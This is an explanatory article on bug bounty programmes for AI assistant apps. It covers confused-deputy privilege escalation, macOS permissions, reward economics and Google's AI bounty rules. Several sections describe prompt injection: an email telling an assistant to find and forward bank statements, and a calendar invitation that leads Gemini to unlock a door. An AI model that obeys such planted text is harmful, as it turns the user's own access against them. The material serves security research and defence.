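# Bug bounties for privilege escalation through AI assistant apps

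## How an assistant app can lend its powers to an attacker

A bug bounty, or vulnerability reward programme, is a software maker's standing offer to pay outside researchers for reports of security flaws. Such programmes have long covered browsers, phones and operating systems, and as of late 2026 several also cover AI assistant apps. These apps are built on a language model and act for a user on a device or in the user's accounts, for example by reading mail, opening files or controlling other programs. A programme's rules state which flaws qualify and how much the maker pays for them, and they are among the few public signs of where the maker expects attacks. Understanding the rules requires some knowledge of what the attacks look like and how makers handle reports.

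### Escalation and the confused deputy

A Mac user might have a small game that has no permission to read their messages, and an assistant app that they have given that permission so that it can draft replies. If the game tries to open the message database, the operating system blocks it. But if the game can get the assistant to read the messages and pass on the text, the operating system allows this because an approved program is opening the file. The game then has data it was not allowed to read. This is privilege escalation, which means gaining the ability to do something that the system's rules did not allow the attacker to do.

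Whether a flaw counts as a security issue depends on what the attacker could already do. Google's *Bugs with negligible security impact*, a list of reports that its Android programme will not accept, gives the example of an app that has permission to read and write contacts. Its developer finds an SQL injection (a coding flaw in which text supplied as data runs as a database command) that also lets the app read and write contacts. Google does not count this as a security issue, because the app has gained nothing. It would count the flaw if the app had permission only to read contacts and could use the flaw to write them.

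A program in the assistant's position is called a confused deputy, a term from the programmer Norm Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from the timesharing company Tymshare, where users shared a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine. Users could give the compiler the name of a file in which to write debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

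A confused deputy is a program with legitimate powers that someone without those powers tricks into using them on their behalf. Hardy argued that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence attached to it, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the staff added the licence. Patching looked unpromising because a check for the billing file's name would have missed the other sensitive files, and the rule for opening a file had already grown to fourteen logical operators. Hardy proposed that, instead of a file's name, the user hand over a reference (a "capability") that both identifies the file and carries the right to write to it. A user without that right would have no such reference to hand over. The desktop systems on which assistant apps run mostly check which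 program is making the request instead, much as Tymshare's did.

Whether a maker regards such a trick as a flaw depends on what it has promised to defend. Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. It lists ten boundaries in which Microsoft intends to repair flaws, including those between one user and another and between one process and another. It also lists separations that are not boundaries. An administrator who tampers with the main Windows kernel, the core of the system, has not crossed a boundary, because Microsoft already counts administrators as trusted. Such choices reflect a threat model, which is a maker's account of who might attack, what they can already do and what needs protection. The attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can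 try to affect the system. For an assistant app, it includes every web page, email and document that the app reads, which makes it unusually hard to define.

### What a permission covers

On macOS, Transparency, Consent, and Control (TCC) keeps the game away from private files. A program needs the user's consent to open anything in a protected place, and the user usually gives it in a prompt that names the program. According to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, the system has enforced this since macOS 10.15 for Desktop, Documents, Downloads, iCloud Drive and network volumes. Accessibility and automation, which let one program control others, also need consent. Apple's stated reason is that they might otherwise circumvent the remaining protections, so this requirement is in effect a rule against confused deputies.

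macOS Mojave put the data of Mail, Messages and Safari under a broad permission called Full Disk Access, according to TidBITS's *Mojave's New Security and Privacy Protections Face Usability Challenges* (2018). Apple's *Change Privacy & Security settings on Mac* describes it as access to all files on the computer, including other apps' data, Time Machine backups and certain administrative settings. Help Net Security's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (2026) explains that the permission largely bypasses TCC's protections so that backup apps can work. An assistant that needs to read one conversation in Messages may therefore hold a permission designed for copying the whole disk.

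No program can give itself Full Disk Access through its code. The user has to switch it on in the system settings, as Shivam (2026) stresses in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, but this is not a large step. When a program without the permission tries to read a protected file, macOS refuses, but the program can then appear on the Full Disk Access list with its switch off, and the developer can direct the user to that screen. In November 2026, International Business Times UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* described this as the current behaviour.

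Full Disk Access cannot override ordinary file permissions, the older rules about which user may open which file, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025). In macOS 27, Apple also moved the database in which TCC keeps the user's choices, and an attacker with Full Disk Access can no longer alter those choices, according to a comment quoted in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*. Such restrictions make a program that already has access more useful to an attacker, because ordinary programs can reach less by themselves.

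TCC also determines whose permissions apply when one program starts another. It follows what The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) calls the attribution chain back to an app with a visible interface. Command-line tools started from Terminal, the Mac's command window, generally use Terminal's permissions. A user who wants such a tool to have Full Disk Access therefore gives it to Terminal, and other commands run there get it too. Commands that an assistant app runs for its user would ordinarily get the app's permissions in the same way.

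These checks cover which program requests access and what it wants to open, but not why it requests access or who prompted it to. This hardly matters for a backup program, whose code does little besides copy files. Shivam contrasts this with an assistant, which has no fixed set of tasks and can read a file, interpret it and act on what it finds. A permission granted so that the assistant can find a restaurant booking also lets it collect a year of private messages, if anyone can persuade it to do so. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that Apple announced and began testing narrower choices and plainer warnings in October and November 2026, while leaving existing permissions valid.

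By default, Android runs every app in a sandbox with access to only a limited range of system resources, according to Google's *App security*. Google's *Permissions on Android* distinguishes three types of permission: normal permissions, which carry little risk; signature permissions, which the system reserves for apps signed with the same certificate as the app or system that defines them; and runtime permissions, for which the user sees a prompt. Google's *Runtime permissions* also classes SMS access as "hard-restricted", which means that the installer, such as the Play Store, has to put the app on an allowlist and users cannot do this by hand.

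Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 security is shifting toward user consent and transparency* notes that Windows long trusted desktop programs by default. Where that still holds, the game in the example may be able to read many of the user's files on its own, and would gain little from tricking the assistant except access to the user's online accounts. Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* announced a move towards phone-style permissions for apps and AI agents in February 2026. Microsoft had already previewed a different approach, described in its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), which gives each agent its own Windows account, separate from the user's, and lets it request access to six common folders, including Documents and Downloads. An attacker who tricks an agent confined in this way gains less access.

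### A program already on the device

A local attacker can already run a program on the victim's device, with limited rights. Often the victim installed it, thinking it was something else. The program cannot read messages or mail, so it looks for an assistant app that can, and then for a way to influence that app. The assistant may accept commands from other programs without checking which program sent them, or load add-ons from a folder that any program can change. The attacker's program then makes the assistant read a protected file. The operating system allows this because the assistant has permission, and the attacker's program collects the result. The user sees no prompt because they granted the assistant that permission months earlier.

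The attacker gains whatever permissions the user granted the assistant, and possibly a way into any accounts connected to it. The assistant's maker is usually the one who must fix the flaw, and can have the app verify its callers and refuse to run code that others could have altered.

Sometimes, however, the deputy is part of the operating system, and only the operating system's maker can repair it. Mysk's *CVE-2026-28910* (2026) describes such a flaw in Archive Utility, the built-in compression tool of macOS. The flaw would have exposed an assistant's users even if the assistant's own code were flawless. An attacker could use it to read files in Desktop and Documents even after the user had chosen "Don't Allow", reach the stored data of apps such as Signal and WhatsApp, and replace the executable code of other installed apps.

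wts.dev's *Can You Really Trust That Permission Pop-Up On macOS?* describes a flaw that let one program make macOS show a permission prompt that appeared to come from a second program, then apply the user's answer to a third. A user who meant to grant permission to a familiar assistant could have granted it to malware.

On macOS, TCC exists to restrain programs that are already running, so an attacker who runs code on the device may still have something to gain from an assistant app's permissions. This makes the case for paying a bounty much stronger on macOS than on a system where programs can read each other's files anyway.

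### A web page or an email

In prompt injection, an attacker places text where an assistant will read it, such as a web page or email, and the assistant follows the text as if it were the user's instruction. The attacker needs no program on the victim's device, and may need only the victim's email address to begin.

Suppose the attacker emails the user a passage instructing any assistant that reads it to search for bank statements and forward them. The user later asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail. The app combines its maker's instructions, the user's request and the text of the email into a single input for the language model. If the model's output follows the attacker's passage, the app calls its search tool and then its mail tool, both with the user's permissions. According to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National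 Cyber Security Centre, there is a fairly clear limit to what the attacker can gain, which is the worst they could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. Many attempts will fall well short of that limit, since the model may not follow the passage, the app may require the user to confirm, or the attacker may find no way to get the data out.

Prompt injection is hard to fix. Database programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart. David C argues that a language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text before it. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Hardy's compiler kept the user's file name and its own in different places, but a model receives its user's words and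 a stranger's in one stream.

The assistant's maker can reduce the risk by training the model to prioritize genuine instructions or by marking outside text as data, but David C puts more weight on limits that do not depend on the model. He cites a rule that came out of an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email could not open the user's files. The rule would also block tasks people want assistants to do, such as filing an invoice that arrived this morning. Makers of operating systems can offer narrower permissions, and a connected service can require confirmation before it sends or deletes anything, but neither can stop the model from following instructions in outside text.

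Microsoft warns on its page about experimental agentic features that malicious content in a document or on the screen can override an agent's instructions and lead to stolen data or installed malware. If everyone expects some prompt injections to succeed, finding another phrasing that works is not much of a discovery, so a bug bounty programme has to decide whether to pay for the injection itself or only for the harm that follows.

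### The maker's servers

Much of an assistant's work happens away from the device, and the maker's servers may store conversations, uploaded files and access tokens. An access token here is a string of characters that a connected service, such as a mail provider, issues when the user links an account. Anyone who has the token can generally enter the account without the password, within the limits the service set for it.

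Here the attacker may need only an internet connection and an ordinary account with the assistant. For example, a server might return a stored conversation to anyone who supplies its number, without checking whose it is. The attacker could then read other people's conversations by trying other numbers. A similar flaw in the part of the system that stores access tokens could also expose their mail or calendars. The server is itself a confused deputy, because it uses its permission to read every record on behalf of a user who may read only their own. Victims don't have to install or open anything, and a single flaw may expose many of them.

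Only the assistant's maker can repair the server. The connected service can cancel the exposed tokens, and can limit the damage in advance by issuing short-lived tokens with few permissions. The operating system's maker cannot help, because once an assistant app has copied messages from a Mac to a server, TCC has no control over the copy.

### What happens to a report

Suppose a researcher finds that any program on a Mac can make a certain assistant app read the user's messages. The researcher first needs to check scope, which is the set of products, kinds of flaw and conditions of attack for which a programme accepts reports or pays. Scope also helps determine whom to tell, since the assistant's maker, Apple and a connected mail service may each run a programme and each may consider the flaw someone else's responsibility. The conditions of attack exclude many reports. Google rejects Android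 flaws that appear only on rooted phones, whose owners have removed the normal restrictions. It also generally rejects reports that an app draws over other apps' screens, reasoning that the user approved this, unless the drawing interferes with something such as the user's understanding of a permission prompt. A maker could apply the same reasoning to an assistant whose user had agreed to broad access.

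Google warns researchers against demonstrations that directly call an internal function no real app could reach. It also asks anyone whose report is based only on reading code to show how an attacker could reach the flaw. Exploits are harder to prove in assistants because a model may follow an injected instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next, so a count of successes over repeated attempts is better evidence than one recording.

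The maker then does a first review, called triage, to decide whether the report is valid, new and in scope, and how severe the flaw is. For Windows, Microsoft normally issues a security update if the flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, by default, it will only consider a change in a later version. Microsoft does not by default repair flaws in User Account Control, which asks for an administrator's consent before system-wide changes, and the bounty does not cover them. However, Microsoft states that its bounty programmes cover many other protective features whose flaws it does not repair by default. Severity usually depends on how much the attacker gains, how many people are at risk and how much the victim has to do.

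A report can fail at this stage after months of work. *Reporting a Full Disk Access Bug to Apple* reproduces the account of a Mac user who found that apps could still reach the Mail folder after he withdrew their Full Disk Access. He reported it in September 2023. In November Apple asked for videos, code and screenshots, and by February 2024 it had closed the case, saying it could not identify a security issue.

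If two researchers report the same flaw, programmes commonly pay only the first and treat the second report as a duplicate. Duplicates are harder to identify for prompt injection than for a missing check in a server, because two different emails may exploit the same weakness in the model. Each programme pays according to its own scale, some on accepting the report and others after the repair.

A fix does not always reach every user. Apple corrected the misleading permission prompt in macOS Sequoia 15.5, but not in the updates to the older Ventura and Sonoma that it released the same day. According to the account on wts.dev, the researcher who found the flaw noticed that the notes for those updates did not credit him, tested Sonoma and found that the attack still worked. Apple's reporting portal listed the issue as addressed "in all planned releases", and Apple later confirmed that it would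 not fix the older versions. Researchers learn about incomplete fixes like this partly through disclosure, the publication of a flaw's details. Bounty programmes usually ask researchers to delay disclosure until a fix is out or an agreed period has passed.

Programmes also commonly offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, for example by testing only on their own accounts and stopping once they have proved the flaw. Without permission, the same tests could break computer misuse laws in many countries. The promise binds only the company that makes it, so testing an assistant app connected to another company's mail service may require permission from both companies.

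## What a reward can and cannot say about expected attacks

Software makers publish the rewards they pay for each kind of flaw. They set these rewards to get people to look for flaws and report them, and the amount needed depends on the researchers at least as much as on the attackers. The largest rewards therefore don't necessarily show where a maker expects the worst attacks.

### Whether a search is worth starting

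Suppose a researcher is considering whether to look for a certain flaw. Let p be the chance of finding it, q the chance that the maker accepts the report, and R the reward. On average the search earns p × q × R, so it is worth starting if

p × q × R > C + A

where C is the cost of looking, such as test devices and paid accounts, and A is what the same hours would earn in their best alternative use.

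Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and R = $30,000. The search then earns $600 on average, so it isn't worth starting if C and A together come to $1,500. If the maker rewrites its scope to accept most reports of this kind and q rises to 0.8, the search earns $2,400 on average and becomes worth starting. Raising the reward to $120,000 under the old scope would have the same effect on the average. The two changes are therefore worth the same on average to this researcher, although the scope change is more likely to go unnoticed. Someone who lives off bounties would probably prefer the scope change, because it brings a payment in eight searches out of a hundred instead of two.

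The invented q of 0.2 is close to the rate seen in practice. Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer (2025), in *Platform Openness*, analysed over 480,000 submissions made from 2012 to mid-2021 to Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts bounty programmes for other companies. Of the submissions to paying programmes, 18.5% earned money. Results differed greatly between people, with the top 100 users sending in nearly 23% of all submissions and collecting 44% of the money. Results also differed between programmes. The odds that a submission described a new flaw were 1.8 times as high in invitation-only programmes as in public ones.

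A can change without any decision by a maker. Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues found in *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (2022) that submissions to Bugcrowd and the number of new researchers both rose when many researchers lost their jobs or were put on leave because of Covid-19. The study compared March to May of each year from 2017 to 2021, according to a column about it for CEPR, an economic research network. The newcomers also affected q, because valid duplicates grew faster than other submissions and each report had a smaller chance of being first.

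Rules about how to report mostly affect C. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models platforms that demand working demonstrations, take deposits or cap the number of reports. In the model, researchers join until the last one just breaks even, so a higher cost of taking part drives some of them out. In the base case, the pool of experts shrank from about 26 to about 9 while the bounty stayed the same. The extra cost did not affect attackers, since they report nothing. These figures come from a calibrated model, not a count of real people, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

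Their work extends the model in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024), a more elaborate version of the inequality above. In that model, an expert gains reputation as well as money from a valid report, and p falls as rivals search harder. Reputation matters in practice too. Nearly half of the programmes in the Bugcrowd data paid nothing yet still received submissions, though most submissions went to programmes that paid.

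### Working back from a reward

Rearranging the inequality gives (C + A) / (p × q) as the smallest reward that will get the researcher to look. If C + A is $1,500 and q is 0.2, that reward is $75,000 when p is 0.1 and $750,000 when p is 0.01. The second figure is higher only because the flaw is harder to find, since the formula doesn't include the harm an attacker could do with it.

A sensible maker will not pay more for a report than the report is worth to it, so the harm it fears limits the reward. A large reward that it has actually paid therefore indicates a rough minimum for that harm. A small reward does not indicate a maximum, because the maker may be getting serious reports cheaply. A reward that is never paid does not indicate a minimum either, because offering a million dollars that nobody can claim costs almost nothing and makes good publicity.

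The harm a maker fears also differs from the number of attacks it expects. In Gal-Or's model, as Oyama and colleagues restate it, the maker's expected loss to attackers is the chance that a severe flaw remains at release, times the number of attackers, times each attacker's chance of finding it first, times the damage. That loss may be large because many attackers would each do moderate damage, or because one capable group would do a great deal. Even a reward that tracked the expected loss perfectly would not show which of these the maker expects.

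A reward does not perfectly track the harm a maker expects from attacks. A high reward may also mean that the flaw is so rare that nobody would look for it at a lower price, or that someone else may be bidding for it. A low reward may mean that the maker expects little harm, that it expects too many flaws of this kind to afford a high price for each, or that it has little money to spend. Some makers may also want to reduce their reviewers' workload. In the model of Oyama and colleagues, a maker that keeps adjusting its bounty can lower it to reduce the number of researchers, and therefore the number of reports. *How to Make My Bug Bounty Cost-effective?* presents another game-theoretical model, which likewise treats damage as one cost alongside those of bounties, responses and patches.

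Each explanation would leave other traces, some of which outsiders can look for.

| Reward | Possible reason | What else one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| High | Great harm | The same kind of flaw pays far less in a less sensitive product, and the maker repairs it urgently |
| High | A rare flaw | Many researchers try and few collect, and the maker raises the reward after long gaps |
| High | Rival buyers | Brokers advertise for the same flaw, or it turns up in real attacks before anyone reports it |
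| Low | Little harm | The maker also rates such flaws as minor and leaves them for a later version |
| Low | Many expected flaws | Payments and duplicates are frequent, and the maker works on limiting damage more than on single repairs |
| Low | A small budget | The maker pays little for everything, including flaws that it calls critical |

Apple, for example, may have reduced its rewards for TCC flaws because it expected them to do little harm or because it expected there to be many of them, but hardly because it was short of money. Severity ratings and repair times would help to decide between the first two explanations. The most useful number would be how many people searched for such a flaw and gave up, but even Apple doesn't have it, because it knows only about the people who submitted something.

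### Google's increase of July 2024

The best evidence on how researchers respond to money comes from a change in the main bounty programme for Google's own services. In July 2024 Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive services, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010, but left rewards for its lowest-priority products unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) compares the eighteen months before the change with the six months after it. Wang, Banchio and colleagues, who wrote the paper, all had a Google affiliation, which gave them access to the internal records. The data cover 957 flaws from 487 researchers, excluding duplicates and anything found through special grants and events.

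They measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. The number of flaws rose 37%, from 35.4 to 48.3 a month, while the average payment rose 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175, so the elasticity was about 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.45). At that rate, doubling the payments would increase the number of flaws by about a fifth.

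In Tier 0, the most sensitive services, the number of flaws rose from 0.33 to 3.33 a month while the average payment slightly more than doubled, an elasticity of 7.24. That estimate is imprecise because it rests on few flaws, about six in eighteen months before the increase and about twenty in six months after it. Its confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4. Even the low end is about ten times the overall elasticity, so the response was probably much stronger for these services. The number of reports that Google's reviewers singled out for exceptional quality also rose more than average in response to higher payments, with an elasticity of 2.16.

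Reports of flaws that reviewers rated high or critical in severity responded to the higher rewards only slightly more than average, at 0.26. This is likely because much of the new money depended on the tier of the service under attack, whereas severity describes the attack itself. The share of flaws in Google's ordinary applications roughly halved even though rewards for many of those flaws had also risen, so researchers seem to have moved to where rewards had risen most.

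It is less certain that the reward caused the rise in the total. Wang and colleagues tested whether the monthly count jumped in July 2024 relative to the trend on either side. They found a jump of about two Tier 0 flaws a month, which would be unlikely by chance (p-value 0.005). The jump for all flaws together was thirteen a month, but its p-value was 0.095, which most researchers would call inconclusive. When they left out Google's cloud products, which got their own programme in October 2024, the rise in the total disappeared but the rise in high-value flaws remained. Two other Google programmes, whose rewards stayed the same, showed no significant change in flaw counts.

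Those two programmes also show that average payments are an unreliable measure of changes in the list. Their average rose by 76% in the same period although the list stayed the same, presumably because the mix of flaws changed. In the main programme, part of the 177% must come from the shift towards better-paid flaws, so the overall elasticity of 0.21 may be too low.

After the rewards rose, about as many people sent in a first report each month as before, but a few of these newcomers were unusually productive, and veterans found more Tier 0 flaws than they had earlier. The inequality would predict this if most people have a very small p for such flaws, because tripling R would then change the decisions of only a few strong researchers.

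Google had not substantially changed these rewards since 2013, so as an estimate of the threat, the June 2024 list was about eleven years out of date. The reward for Tier 0 services then tripled within a month, but the danger to them probably did not. Comparisons within one list are better evidence. After the increase, a flaw that let an attacker run code on Google's servers paid $101,010 in a Tier 0 service and at most $5,000 in the lowest-priority products. Because the kind of flaw is the same, much of the gap probably reflects how much Google has to lose, though Tier 0 services may also be harder to break into. Researchers usually receive less than the maximum. The average payment for a Tier 0 flaw after the increase was $16,626, about a sixth of the maximum.

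The study's main comparison stops at the end of 2024 because in 2025 other companies raised their rewards and AI tools for finding flaws spread. The total kept growing until at least September 2025, but the number of Tier 0 flaws seemed to taper off later in the year. Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining flaws may have been harder to find. If so, the same reward would bring in fewer reports over time.

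### Older evidence from HackerOne

Google's overall figure is close to an earlier estimate. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, used data from HackerOne, which is a platform like Bugcrowd and employed Ng at the time. From over 3,800 monthly observations of programmes between August 2014 and January 2020, they estimated an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme. Such a programme received four valid reports a month, so doubling its bounty would have brought less than one more a month.

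Sridhar and Ng concluded that researchers are "largely motivated by non-pecuniary factors", such as experience and reputation. The Google data suggest that this conclusion was too broad. Sridhar and Ng could not measure how severe the flaws were, and they suspected that this made their estimate too low. HackerOne's programme managers had also told them that the best researchers respond to price but beginners hardly do, which fits what happened with Tier 0 flaws.

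They also could not measure scope. Their main model explained less than 4% of the variation in the number of reports, and about 39% once it allowed for fixed differences between programmes. Those differences had little to do with a company's revenue, fame or industry. Scope and how strictly a company reviews reports are obvious candidates. Both affect q, which nobody in this literature has measured as carefully as R.

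*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examines why researchers leave one programme for another, using data from 35 public HackerOne programmes up to February 2016. It calculates the expected payoff by multiplying the chance of finding k flaws by the total reward for them. Within one programme, a researcher's total reward grew as k^1.40, but the frequency of finding that many flaws fell as k^−1.85. The product falls as k^−0.45, so the expected payoff at the tenth flaw is about 35% of that at the first. Across all programmes, the exponents were 1.24 and −1.05, and the product rises slowly, as k^0.19. Higher rewards for later flaws within one programme did not make up for the difficulty of finding them, so a researcher did better by moving to another.

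The programmes themselves showed the same pattern. Discoveries peaked within weeks of a launch and then fell roughly as time to the power −0.4, so the rate in the tenth week would be about 40% of the first week's. Maillart and colleagues also found that doubling the number of researchers was associated with slightly more than twice as many flaws. They took this as a sign that each researcher brings different skills and soon runs out of flaws to find.

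They further reported that each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to an existing one. Sridhar and Ng objected that the causation might run the other way, since companies may sign up when they see existing programmes doing well. To avoid this problem, they predicted the number of launches from the data breaches reported in the United States over the preceding nine months, which might frighten companies into joining. By this method, the estimated effect on existing programmes was small and not statistically significant. The later Google study does not resolve the question. Only a handful of researchers switched between Google's own programmes, probably because the software differs so much, and Wang and colleagues knew of no study of how easily researchers shift effort between programmes.

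The evidence that reports decline as a programme ages is stronger. In Sridhar and Ng's data, a programme at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer reports a month than one at the 25th, a large drop against a median of four. Zrahia and colleagues confirmed the decline on Bugcrowd and also found that it reverses temporarily when an invitation-only programme opens to everyone. Across 86 programmes that made this change, submissions rose by an average of about 23 a week, including six new flaws and seven duplicates. Most of the increase had gone after three or four weeks. An outsider who watched only the companies' reward lists would have missed the change in who could take part.

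### Rival buyers

A researcher who finds a flaw may be able to sell it to someone other than the maker. Exploit brokers buy working attacks and resell them. According to Wang and colleagues, brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bug bounties, but for a much narrower selection of flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite work by Luca Allodi on criminal markets, which found that exploit prices there were comparable to or higher than legitimate bounties, and that new exploits appeared slowly.

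A rival offer raises A in the inequality for anyone willing to accept it, so the maker has to pay more to receive the report. The maker does not have to match the offer in full, because selling to criminals carries legal risk and many researchers would refuse on principle. Maillart and colleagues argued that makers can also compete by paying quickly and predictably, since uncertainty about a bounty makes the black market more attractive. Doing so would improve q without changing R.

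Weak evidence suggests that rival demand for flaws affects which ones makers hear about. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries, and retailers about 1.4 fewer, though they did not consider either estimate significant at the usual 5% level. They linked the result to a suggestion by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, that researchers consider what else they could do with a flaw. Stolen bank details are easy to turn into money and are worth more than stolen social media logins. But Sridhar and Ng acknowledged that banks may also have better defences, which would leave fewer flaws to report.

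A maker worried about rival buyers can respond without raising its rewards. In *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, an older account of work with researchers from MIT and Harvard, HackerOne reported that price alone does not control the market for unpatched flaws. It recommended encouraging better tools for finding flaws as a more efficient way to reduce the stock that attackers hold. Spending on such tools does not appear in a list of rewards.

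### From web flaws to assistant apps

These studies mostly describe ordinary companies' systems and Google's online services before 2025. How far they apply to assistant apps depends on the kind of flaw.

Flaws in an assistant maker's servers are the closest match. Many web services also fail to check who owns a stored record, and Google's list includes that fault. A higher reward for the most sensitive systems would probably have the same effect here as in July 2024, influencing a few skilled people and hardly affecting the rest.

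Finding a flaw that lets a program on a Mac use an assistant's permissions takes knowledge of macOS that most web researchers lack. Few people moved between Google's own bounty programmes, so a higher reward would probably attract existing Mac specialists first and newcomers only slowly. An assistant's maker might therefore have to pay a lot for such flaws even if it thought attackers were unlikely to use them.

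For prompt injection, p is high because it may be easy to find wording that makes an assistant misbehave, but makers may not pay for the wording alone, which would make q very low. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.025, a reward of $30,000 gives an average of $600, the same as in the first example. A higher reward would lead to more searching for a rare flaw, but for prompt injection it would mostly bring the maker more reports to reject. A maker could therefore offer a low reward for prompt injection even if it expects such attacks every day.

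Wang and colleagues could calculate elasticities because Google's engineers trace each report to an underlying fault and merge duplicates. Duplicates are hard to identify for prompt injection, so an elasticity there would depend heavily on how the maker chose to count reports.

The decline in reports as a programme ages may be weaker for assistants. Makers keep replacing the underlying model and connecting the app to new tools, and each change can create new flaws. Sridhar and Ng expected a wider scope to offset some of the decline, and Maillart and colleagues advised makers to point researchers towards major updates. If so, a steady flow of reports about an assistant would be weak evidence that its maker had neglected it.

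Rival buyers' demand for flaws in assistants is hard to estimate because none of these studies examined it. A prompt injection that works only on some attempts and may fail with the next model seems hard for a broker to sell, while a flaw that exposed many users' access tokens would be valuable to almost any attacker. If so, rival demand might help explain a high reward for server flaws but not one for prompt injection.

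The study of Google's programmes contains one direct piece of evidence about AI products. In 2025 Google added them to its abuse programme, one of the two comparison programmes whose rewards had stayed similar since 2022. Reports of exceptional quality then increased across the two programmes, and most of the additional ones concerned the AI products. The change of scope seems to have attracted good researchers without a general rise in rewards, much as a higher q did in the worked example. But AI tools for finding flaws were spreading in the same year, and Wang and colleagues do not separate the two effects. When AI-assisted reports surged in 2026, finding flaws took less effort and reviewers had more reports to reject, so elasticities from 2024 and earlier may no longer hold, even for the web services on which researchers measured them.

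## What Apple, Google and Microsoft pay for

Apple, Google and Microsoft each make an assistant as well as operating systems that assistant apps run on, so a researcher may deal with them as the maker of the assistant or of the permissions it misuses. Google has detailed rules for flaws in its own AI products. Apple's rules mostly concern its devices and their permissions, and Microsoft's criteria for Windows depend on which security boundary an attacker crosses. All three revise their terms, so a bounty amount is hard to interpret without its date.

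### Google's programme for AI products

Google opened a separate bounty programme for its AI products on 6 October 2025. Until then, researchers had reported flaws in those products to its abuse programme, which covers features that work as designed but can be misused. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) presented the change as a simplification, with a single set of rules and reward tables for both abuse and security flaws.

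The highest base reward in Google's AI bug bounty program is $20,000, for what Google calls a rogue action, an attack that makes an AI product change a victim's account or data, or act in the world, against the victim's interest. That amount applies to flagship products, which are the Gemini apps and the AI features of Search and the core Workspace apps, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. In standard products, such as AI Studio and the coding agent Jules, a rogue action pays up to $15,000. Theft of sensitive data pays up to $15,000 in both tiers and up to $10,000 in Google's other AI products. An outstanding report can earn up to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

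Rewards depend much less on the product in Google's AI bounty programme than in its main programme, where the same flaw could pay twenty times as much in a Tier 0 service as in the lowest-priority products. The maximum reward for a rogue action is only a quarter lower in the standard tier than in the flagship tier, and the maximum for data theft is the same in both. Google may think that an AI product with access to someone's data can do similar harm in either tier.

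SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks (wording that gets a model past its restrictions) and alignment issues are out of scope for Google's bounty program. Yet Google's examples of qualifying flaws include a prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door. Another summarises all of a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*.

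Google does not pay for reports of getting a model to produce the wrong output, but it does pay for reports of injections that harm someone else. If a user types a prompt and Gemini replies with something offensive, the user requested that output and nobody else has lost anything. If an attacker hides an instruction in a calendar invitation, and the victim's front door unlocks when they ask Gemini about the day's appointments, Gemini has acted as a confused deputy by using the victim's access to carry out the attacker's instruction.

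The possible fixes also differ. Kotsovinos and Flynn want people to report content problems through the product's feedback button because it records the context and model version, which Google's safety teams need for retraining. When a stranger's instruction can unlock a door, Google can fix the problem more directly by requiring the user to confirm before the lock opens, even if the model still follows the stranger's text.

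The same prompt injection may earn nothing in one product and $20,000 in another, depending on what the assistant can do there. If Google connects an assistant to a new kind of device, injections that used to earn nothing may start to qualify without any change to the rules.

Google made a similar distinction before the new programme existed. In March 2025, its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the state of the victim's account or assets. The rules excluded jailbreaks and false answers in the researcher's own session. They also excluded harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already made possible, much as Google's Android programme rejects flaws that give an app no new abilities.

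Google's older rules based the reward on an attack's impact and probability. A report rated high on both could earn up to $13,337, while one rated high on impact but low on probability earned $1,337. To assess probability, Google considered whether the attacker had to guess a victim's ID or already have access to the victim's device or account, and how likely the victim was to notice. Requiring local access would therefore have counted against a report, though Google did not say by how much. Few bounty rules tie payment so closely to likelihood, but the rating describes how easily someone could carry out a particular attack and does not predict how many people will try.

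### Agents in Chrome

Chrome's agent, which can browse, click and fill in forms for the user, has its own bounty. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) announced in December 2025 that Google would pay up to $20,000 for demonstrated breaches of the agent's security boundaries. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reported that Google lowered its Chrome payouts in April 2026, so the $20,000 maximum may no longer apply.

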